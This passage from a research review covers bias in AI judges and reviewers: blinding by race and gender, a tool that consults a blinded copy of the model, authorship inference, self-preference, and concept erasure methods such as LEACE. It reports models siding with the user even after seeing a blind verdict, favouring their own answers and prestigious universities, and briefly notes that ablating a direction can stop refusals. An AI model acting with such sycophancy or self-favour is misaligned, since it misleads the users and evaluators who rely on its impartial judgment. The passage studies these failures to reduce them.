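They built the versions from templates because their original dataset, written by a language model, turned out to be unreliable. Of its 1,890 sets of prompts that should have differed only by race, 1,729 also differed in some other way. For example, it described a 60-year-old white woman hoping to join the military as "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman as "young". A model that preferred the second applicant might have been responding to that word rather than to race.

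The table gives the average distance, in logits, between a model's answer to a prompt that mentioned race and gender and its answer to the blind version.

| What the prompt asked | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What it would have decided had it not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
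| To judge only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the instruction that asked most directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. A distance of 9.24 logits changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 10,000.

The first three instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, though, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when the prompt told it to ignore gender or imagine not knowing it. Someone who looked only at the average differences would have judged the instructions a partial success.

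Both results can be true because a shift that affects all eight versions of a scenario doesn't show up as a difference between them. Qwen already said "yes" more readily when it knew the person's race and gender, and each instruction strengthened this tendency. GPT-4.1 also became more favourable when told to ignore race and gender. The invented essay scores at the start of the report followed the same pattern.

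In some scenarios the models also overcorrected. When deciding on a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. In the same scenario, telling Qwen not to discriminate moved it from favouring women by 0.22 logits to favouring men by 1.19.

These distances don't show how many decisions changed. A model that moves from 5 logits in favour of "yes" to 10 was nearly certain to answer "yes" before and still is. Christian and Mazor also don't report how the instructions affect a scenario that is already blind, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues made that comparison for their warning about previous scores. Some of the extra distance could therefore come from the instruction's wording rather than race or gender. Either way, the instruction fails to reproduce the blind verdict.

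### Why redacting in the same conversation fails

The last row of the table shows an attempt to get the benefit of blinding without starting again. The user showed the model the full scenario and asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. The experimenters inserted a correct redaction as if the model had written it, so that poor editing could not explain a failure. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted version alone.

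Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers overall. But the answers differed from the blind ones much more than if the user had asked for nothing. GPT-4.1 said "yes" too often, and Qwen said "no" too often.

The original stayed in the conversation alongside the redacted copy, so a language model could still draw on it for every word it produced. Asking the model to imagine that it hadn't seen the original also gave it a different task from that of the blind copy of the model. Since the two models erred in opposite directions, the odd set-up of the conversation may have mattered more than any particular fact about the person. If a developer asks a judge model to anonymise an essay and then mark it in the same chat, the judge isn't blinded, so the redacted text has to go into a new conversation.

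### Letting a model consult a blinded copy of itself

Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for blinding themselves. The model writes a prompt, and the tool sends it to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's reply. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the reply is the model's own verdict, made without that information.

The models called the tool mainly when they were told to ignore something or to imagine not knowing it, and even then only in a minority of cases. Many of the prompts they wrote also contained "he" or "she".

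| Instruction | Qwen used the tool | GPT-4.1 used the tool | Qwen's calls with gendered pronouns | GPT-4.1's calls with gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| Not to discriminate | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| To ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% | 78% | 33% |
| What it would have decided had it not known | 8% | 35% | 65% | 18% |

GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these calls. Qwen stated the race in 7% to 8% of them and the gender in 10% to 16%. Some calls left out the question itself, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 made a call without gendered pronouns in only about 16% of cases, and Qwen in about 7%.

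To find out what would happen if the redactions were good, the experimenters wrote them themselves and showed each model the blinded copy's answer. They then calculated how likely the model was to say "yes" in the end:

P(yes) = *b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *q*

Here *b* is the probability that the blinded copy answers "yes", *p* is the probability that the model answers "yes" when the copy does, and *q* is the probability that the model answers "yes" when the copy answers "no". A model that always follows the copy has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so its final answer always matches the blind one. If the copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the model follows it 95% of the time whichever answer it gives, the model's final answer is "yes" 77% of the time.

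Both models nearly always deferred. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than with any other method, and they no longer significantly favoured any race or gender.

This result supports blinding more than it supports the tool. If a developer already has software that redacts correctly, it is simpler to send the redacted case to the model and use that verdict. The tool is useful when nobody knows in advance what needs hiding and the model has to decide, which these two models did badly. Both models are now old, and Christian and Mazor expect that a better description of the tool, or training in its use, would help. The tool also has the advantage of leaving a record, so anyone can read what the model sent to its copy, what the copy returned and whether the model followed it.

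### Taking the user's side

This record was most informative in a second experiment, on models' tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over how soon to wash the dishes, with an account from each party. The user labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side" and asked the model which it would side with. Other versions swapped the labels and the order but kept the wording of the accounts the same.

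Support for a party rose by an average of 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1 when that party became the user. A model that judged only the accounts would support the same party whichever one was the user. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

Instructions barely reduced Qwen's shift, which stayed above 11 logits with every prompt. They reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, except for the instruction not to be sycophantic, which made the model side against the user by 5.9 logits.

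For the blind version, the experimenters replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the verdict of its blinded copy in 79% of cases overall, 83% when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it hadn't. Qwen followed its copy's verdict in 94% and 89% of these cases respectively, although these rates are inconsistent with the overall rate of 85% that the paper also gives. Both models still favoured the user, but much less than with an instruction alone.

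Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overruled a blind verdict they had seen. "Knowingly" may be too strong. The full model still had the "my side" label in its prompt, and the same bias towards the user could have affected its final answer even if it didn't recognise this as favouritism. The overruling does show that giving a model a blind opinion isn't enough to make its final decision blind, so if that decision has to be blind, the blinded copy should make it.

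On their own, the models used the tool badly in these disputes. Qwen almost never called it. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, but most often when nobody had asked it to be impartial, and it often didn't give its copy enough information to decide.

### Working out what the redaction removed

The experimenters' redactions were thorough partly because the scenarios were short and mentioned race and gender in predictable places. An application essay is harder to redact. An applicant who writes about netball practice and a brother's bar mitzvah has probably revealed her gender and religion without stating either, just as a college's name can reveal a job applicant's race.

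Staab and colleagues (2024) studied how language models infer an author's private attributes from seemingly innocuous writing. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on anonymising text, builds on their work, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a version of their prompt. The prompt instructs the model to act as an expert investigator, read one Reddit user's comments, reason step by step about content and language, and give its top three guesses for a trait.

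The same ability can help with redaction. In a method Staab and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model guesses the author's traits from a text, a second model edits out the clues, and the two repeat this until little remains to guess from. *GRASP* trains a single small model to do both jobs and to check that the edited text is still readable and means the same. Such a model can run on an organisation's own computers, so the unredacted essays need not be sent to an outside company. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) also tests its anonymisation by comparing how well a model can guess traits before and after.

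A stronger guesser may infer hidden information that a weaker one misses, so the guesser should be at least as capable as the evaluator. Heavy editing also changes what the evaluator is judging. If an essay is about a bar mitzvah, for example, an editor can't remove the religion without changing the essay's subject.

Research papers can reveal who wrote them as well as the author's traits. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors, one of whom had written it. The model had finished training before the papers came out. It ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers who judged five papers each.

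Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers did worse than chance. With only 100 human judgments, the researchers' low score may be partly bad luck, but it makes them a poor baseline for the model.

The result also depends heavily on who the other four candidates are. The paper measured how often the real author was in the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's confidence. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, this group averaged 1.82 names and included the real author 84% of the time. When they came from a database that was better at finding close colleagues, it averaged 2.78 names and included the real author about 51% of the time. Random groups of that average size would include the real author 56% of the time. From an abstract alone, the model could recognise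 an author's field but could not distinguish the author from colleagues working on nearly the same problems. A full paper reveals more about its author through its citations and writing style.

An evaluator that can guess an author when asked may not do so while scoring. The guessing tests measure how much information about the author remains in the text, which limits how far the blinding can be trusted. Finding out whether the evaluator uses that information requires comparing verdicts.

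### Recognising its own writing

Judge models often compare their own answers with those of other models. The answers are unlabelled, but their style may reveal which model wrote them. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) builds on a hypothesis by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) that models prefer their own answers partly because they recognise them.

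Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give a reason for each choice. Each judge then chose between its own answer and another model's. They used only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so they could tell when a judge's preference for its own answer was a mistake. They also showed each pair in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 73% of the time, but its answer was the right one 66% of the time.

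A judge was more likely to choose its own wrong answer if it had identified that answer as its own in a separate test (the correlation was 0.63). Mahbub and Feng therefore tried to disguise the judge's answer by replacing two of its words with synonyms. The table gives results for four of the nine judges. The first two columns cover only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer | After the word swap | Recognised its own answer | After the word swap |
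|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges chose the right answer a little more often after the synonym swap. The swap doesn't seem to have worked by making the answers worse, because judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither answer was their own, and human raters saw no difference in quality.

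However, recognition may not be the main cause. Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it still preferred its own wrong answer in most cases. It gained the most from the word swap, although the swap barely changed how often it identified its own answers.

Disguising a judge's own answer can also lower the judge's accuracy when that answer is the right one. Across all pairs, the swap made six judges more accurate and three less accurate. DeepSeek-V3, which had overrated its own answers, lost 2.8 percentage points.

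Swapping in two synonyms helps a little, but removing all differences in style can make the bias worse. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then became better at picking out their own answer, and preferred it even more when it was wrong.

With the style equalised, the answers still made different claims, and the judge chose the one it agreed with. A judge that thinks the answer is B will favour an answer that says B, whoever wrote it, so this isn't really a failure of blinding. No paraphrase can hide what an answer claims without changing the answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can't be eliminated completely, and recommend not letting a model judge its own work. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) also notes that self-preference persists when authorship is hidden.

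Newer models don't all prefer their own writing. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 90 texts and rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Popov adjusted the self-preference figures for how generous each judge is and how well each model writes.

| Judge | Extra points for text by its own company's model, unlabelled | Extra points when its own text carries its company's label and not a rival's |
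|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave lower scores to its own company's writing. The text itself affected all three judges' scores more than the label did, so hiding the label would remove only a small part of the bias.

### Knowledge that is already in the weights

Redacting the prompt cannot remove what a judge learned in training. Such knowledge caused difficulty for the judges described earlier, which Lee and colleagues asked to grade answers against a false reference.

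On science questions with a false reference, GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the reference, but correctly accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference is "Bing Russell", and the answer matches it. The judge's output gave Shere Khan as the correct answer and marked the matching answer incorrect.

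The failure was usually smaller when the false reference was plausible. Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the failure with different prompts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on science questions when a false reference replaced the true one.

| Prompt | False reference taken from another question | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
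| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |

The direct instruction recovered about a third of the loss when the reference was absurd and hardly any when it was plausible. Reasoning first increased the loss with absurd references. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning first had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge over the reference.

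They conclude that the weakness persists in more capable judges. That holds for several of the models they compared. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B lost more points than the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of their four question sets. It presumably knows at least as much about *The Jungle Book* as GPT-4o does, so the difference is that GPT-5 follows the rule. Blinding cannot remove information that is in a model's weights, but instructing a capable model to disregard it may work.

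A developer can also choose cases where the model has little knowledge of its own. Judges followed a false reference more often on questions about things that change quickly, probably because their own knowledge of those things was weaker. Testing a judge on events that happened after its training comes even closer to a blind baseline.

A model may already know even recent material, though. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the authors' names from ten papers published after GPT-4o-mini's training ended. Without internet access or a list of candidates, the model could still name who wrote six of them, because it had learned of the work from preprints or news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. One extra question per paper, asking the model who wrote it, is a useful check for anyone who blinds an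 AI reviewer.

### Papers with and without their authors' names

After taking this precaution, Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review the ten papers, all from the journal *PNAS*, under 40 invented names. They paired each name in turn with two prestigious universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two little-known public ones in the same states. For each of five questions, such as how good the paper was and whether to reject it, they collected 80,000 responses with a name and 500 without.

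The model, acting as a reviewer, was 1.7 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection when it saw an author; the average rejection rate was 6.7%. An affiliation with one of the lesser-known universities raised the rejection rate by 0.5 points and lowered the quality score by 0.6%. The author's gender and race made very little difference on their own.

On these estimates, even authors at the little-known universities did better than anonymous ones. Comparing only Harvard with Bridgewater State would have shown the small gap between them but not the larger effect of naming an author at all. The blind figure is less certain than the total number of responses suggests, because a rejection rate of about 8% measured on 500 responses can have a standard error of up to 1.2 points. The papers were also good enough to have been published, so few were close to rejection.

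Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, showed four models economics papers under various author names and institutions, and also anonymously. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated the same papers significantly higher when they appeared to come from top male economists or elite universities than when they were anonymous.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 machine learning papers, half of which the conference had accepted. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the ratings in pairs. For the accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version attributed to the higher-ranked university better in 25.2% of pairs and worse in 7.4%, with the rest tied. All nine models favored the higher-ranked universities. Some models'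 reviews made this preference explicit, including one that called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon.

Whole-number ratings hide part of this effect. Ministral 8B gave the two versions the same rating in 94.2% of pairs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then calculated an average rating from the model's probabilities for each possible number. On this measure, the higher-ranked university scored higher in 68.6% of pairs and lower in 26.6%. These percentages include differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so they show the direction of the bias but not its size. The study also had no anonymous version, so it can't show whether the models overrate famous universities or underrate the others.

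In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two models 165 papers in three versions and found no effect. Alharbi also removed reference lists and acknowledgements, which could identify the authors.

| Reviewer | No author | Prestigious affiliation | Obscure affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

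The affiliation also made no significant difference to how many deliberately inserted errors the models found. But the models' scores hardly differed between good and bad papers either. When the models read the text without figures, their average score was between 7.0 and 7.2 both for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and for those they had clearly accepted. The human averages were 3.4 and 6.8. A reviewer that gives every paper about 7 will appear impartial on any test, so Alharbi's result is weak evidence that better reviewers would be unaffected by the author's name.

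More capable models still react to names, even when the name appears only in the filename. In an earlier experiment, Popov submitted four of his own unpublished texts to the same three 2026 models, 152 times under each of six filenames. One filename was "Document", and the other five added that the text came from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The average effects were small. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower with the three AI labels than with the plain filename or "Sergey", Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. On a single text, however, changing the filename shifted the average score by up to 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. Argon scored "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on one text and 0.35 below on another, so its averages for the two names over all four texts were almost the same. An audit that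 reports only averages would miss most of these shifts.

A filename has no bearing on the quality of the writing, so an organisation loses nothing by giving every file a neutral name. It should also submit the texts for its blind baseline in the same way as the real cases, because the method of submission can change a label's effect. When Popov put one of the texts directly in the prompt, the label "Claude" raised the average score Sonnet gave it from 3.56 to 4.25, but when Sonnet opened the same text as an uploaded file, the label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

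## How is a concept removed from a model's internal representations?

If a model can still infer an applicant's gender from a redacted essay, the inference exists only in the model's activations, and ablation is meant to remove it from them.

An activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. When a text is about a woman instead of a man, the point tends to shift in roughly the same direction, whatever else the text says. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers found directions for other concepts and changed a model's behaviour by moving its activations along them. Adding one direction can make a model more honest, and removing another can stop it from refusing requests.

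In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tested how much language models rely on the directions that distinguish parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They removed these directions at every layer and measured how well the models then predicted text. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the prediction error for three of the seven models, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

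| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Part-of-speech directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models must have relied on the directions removed to erase grammar. But the edit probably removed more than grammar, because the edited Pythia 12B did worse on Pythia's data than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, which would score 2.66. The experiment also doesn't show that models represent every concept along a direction.

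### Finding a direction and removing it

Karvonen and Marks used the following procedure to reduce race and gender bias in models' hiring decisions, with one refinement described later.

1. Run the model on two groups of texts that differ in the concept, such as texts about women and texts about men, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations in each group and subtract one mean from the other.
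3. Divide the result by its length to get a unit vector, *u*.
4. For each new activation *v*, calculate its component along *u*, which is *v*·*u*, and change that component.

Ablation in its simplest form sets the component to zero:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*

Affine concept editing sets it to a neutral value *b*, halfway between the components of the two group means:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

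Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the group means are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which has length 2, so *u* is (1, 0). The means have components of 3 and 1 along *u*, so *b* is 2. Ablation changes an activation of (3.4, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), and affine editing changes it to (2, 0.7). An activation of (0.8, 0.7) gives the same results, so the two activations are identical after either edit.

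Ablation and affine editing remove the same information, since their results always differ by the same amount, here (2, 0). That difference affects the later layers, which learned to work with ordinary activations. In the example, most activations have a first number around 1 to 3. Ablation sets this number to zero, which is beyond the mean of the second group, so every text resembles an extreme member of that group. Affine editing moves the activation by 1.4 instead of 3.4 and leaves it at a value that the later layers often receive.

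Karvonen and Marks found that simple ablation worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. Affine editing kept the Gemma-3 models usable, although the smaller one lost 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

Researchers first tried removing concepts from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent one word. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then set the component along that direction to zero in the embeddings of words that should be gender-neutral.

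In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) instead learned from data which directions to remove, using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, to predict a word's gender association. They then removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The initial classification was easier because they had chosen the words by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

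Most of those rounds were probably unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that removing only the difference of means, in a single step, protected similarly against linear classifiers and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Belrose and colleagues then proved why one step is enough. They showed that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. Convex loss functions include the ones normally used to train classifiers.

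Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's mean. If the means are equal, both groups therefore have the same average score. With a convex loss, giving everyone that score does at least as well as giving scores that vary around it, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, a classifier can beat the constant guess by adjusting its scores slightly in the direction of the difference.

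In each round, iterative nullspace projection removes the direction a classifier has learned. That direction usually isn't the difference between the class means, so some of that difference remains and the method needs many rounds. It removed 360 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, whereas LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem, removed 17.

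LEACE makes the smallest change, on average, that equalises the means. For two groups, the formula simplifies to:

*v*′ = *v* − [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*v* − *m*) / *d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*] *d*

Here *d* is the difference of means, *m* is the mean of all the activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates all vary equally and independently, LEACE becomes affine concept editing with the overall mean as its neutral value. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simple ablation is the special case of this where the overall mean is also zero.

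Real activations don't meet these conditions, and ignoring that makes the model's predictions worse. SAL, an earlier method that also equalises the means, doesn't adjust for correlated coordinates or add a constant to preserve the overall mean. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE.

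Karvonen and Marks adjust for variability differently, and their method lacks LEACE's guarantee. They divide each coordinate of the difference of means by its standard deviation before calculating *u*. Suppose the difference is (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then *u* points along (2, 1), and after the edit the group means still differ by (−0.4, 0.8), so a linear classifier could still recover some of the concept. This may not matter much, because they aimed to make decisions less biased, not to erase race and gender completely.

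### What equal means leave behind

Two groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose group A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE would leave all four points where they are. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B.

A linear rule can still classify three of the four points correctly, by assigning a point to A when its coordinates add up to more than 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss and not the number of correct answers. If the score is the sum of the coordinates minus 1, the three correctly classified points are each 1 unit on the right side of zero, but (−1, −1) is 3 units on the wrong side. These cancel out, so scaling up the scores would not reduce the average loss.

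A later layer could separate the groups perfectly. Suppose one unit outputs the sum of a point's coordinates when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same with the sum's sign reversed. Their outputs add up to 2 for both points in A and 0 for both points in B, so the concept lies along a direction again. Language models have thousands of nonlinear units in each layer.

This is one reason to repeat the edit throughout the model. Karvonen and Marks apply theirs at every layer and every position in the text. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, using the activations produced after the earlier layers have been edited. Edits fitted on the unedited model might not match the activations that the edited model produces.

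In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that word embeddings keep much of their gender information after the gender direction is removed. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to group them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original associations with 99.9% accuracy before the edit and 92.5% after it. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

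Some of the surviving information must have been linear, because sorting points into two clusters this way draws a flat boundary between them. The direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose therefore did not capture all of the linear information. The later experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues better shows how much nonlinear information can remain. After their 35 rounds had reduced linear classifiers to guessing, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

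LEACE also equalises the groups' mean representations only over the whole dataset, and they may still differ within parts of it. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and after the edit nurses are still 1 unit higher along some direction than surgeons of the same gender. For women and men to have equal means along it, women must be 0.6 units lower than men in the same job. If male surgeons are at 0, women then average 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and men also average 0.2. A classifier given someone's job could therefore use this direction to infer their gender.

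In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if a concept and a task each have two values and are associated, no edit can equalise the mean representations of the concept's two values both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. They also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four image models they used, information about the erased attribute remained within the task groups. An edit fitted on applicants for many jobs might similarly leave gender readable among applicants for a single job. The edit's guarantee also covers only the data used to fit it, so it may not hold exactly for new applicants.

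### Why probes are unreliable

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Iterative nullspace projection uses probes to find what to remove, and researchers often use probes to check whether a removal has worked. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

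A probe trained to separate women from men by the widest gap can end up using profession as well as gender. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents gender and the second represents profession, and the woman and man who are hardest to tell apart are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They are 2 units apart along the first coordinate but about 2.8 units apart along the diagonal, which combines both coordinates. Training will therefore select the diagonal, provided that it also separates the easier cases.

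Removing this diagonal direction can make a fair classifier unfair. The edit changes an activation (*g*, *p*), where *g* is gender and *p* is profession, to ((*g* − *p*)/2, (*p* − *g*)/2). Suppose a woman at (1, 1) and a man at (−1, 1) have the same profession. Before the edit, a classifier that uses only the second coordinate ignores gender and scores both 1. After the edit, it scores the woman 0 and the man 1.

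Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by applying iterative nullspace projection to classifiers trained not to use the concept. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. On an artificial task, their accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing. On a task of spotting contradictions between sentences, accuracy also fell to chance, except when the concept and the task were uncorrelated. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one test on the artificial task, when accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

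These results also show that it is hard to tell whether a model uses a concept. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Performance can also drop after a concept is removed even if the model never used it, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' classifiers. The part-of-speech experiment calls for the same caution, because nouns and verbs differ in meaning as well as in grammar.

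Taking a difference of means avoids training a probe, but it has a similar weakness. If the texts about women mention nursing more often than the texts about men, the difference will include nursing. The two groups of texts should therefore differ only in the concept. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset, which Christian and Mazor found unreliable in this respect, so the directions may contain more than race and gender.

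### Removing nonlinear traces

Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can erase a concept so that no nonlinear classifier can detect it, without damaging the rest of the activation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes the problem as still largely open.

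Real models probably don't encrypt gender, so practical methods can do better than the worst case. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that even the best earlier methods left gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Their method, Obliviator, transforms the activations with a series of small networks, each trained to reduce a measure of linear and nonlinear dependence on the concept while preserving other information. Nonlinear classifiers could then predict the concept only about as well as chance.

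*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) turns the activation into a code and another (the decoder) rebuilds the activation from that code. The decoder also receives the concept's value, such as "female", so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and any dependence between the code and the concept.

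The two methods were compared on short biographies, where the task is to identify a person's profession from 28 options without revealing their gender. The figures are approximate, and the range for Obliviator covers versions trained with and without the profession labels.

| Model that produced the activations | Gender accuracy after removal | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
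|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A gender accuracy of 56% is close to chance on this dataset, so Llama, at 63%, retained some information about gender. The autoencoder preserves much more about professions. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues identified professions from BERT's activations with 79.3% accuracy before removal and 77.3% after LEACE, which protects only against linear classifiers.

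Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes the concept completely if the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly and the code is independent of the concept. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. The proof doesn't apply exactly to their main experiment, because gender and profession aren't independent. In a simulation, small departures from independence did little damage.

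Removing a concept is also harder when the rest of the model has to keep running, as in a judge model. The later layers can't use the autoencoder's code, because they were trained on ordinary activations. Simai and colleagues could replace each activation with a rebuilt one, but the reconstruction errors would accumulate as the model generates text. To steer a running model away from toxic language, they instead calculate the difference between two rebuilt versions of the activation, one toxic and one not, and add it to the original. This disrupts the model less, but whatever the decoder fails to capture about the concept stays in the activation.

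### More selective edits

Linear methods can also remove useful information along with the concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, which equalises the group means, as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label.

They edited the last layer of three Llama models and gave them unfinished sentences about people in various jobs. They wanted the models to stop using stereotypes, such as the idea that plumbers are men, but keep using facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows the number by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied for each one-point rise in a job's stereotype score or factual score, so 1 means no effect.

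| Model | Stereotype, unedited | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLICE | Fact, unedited | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
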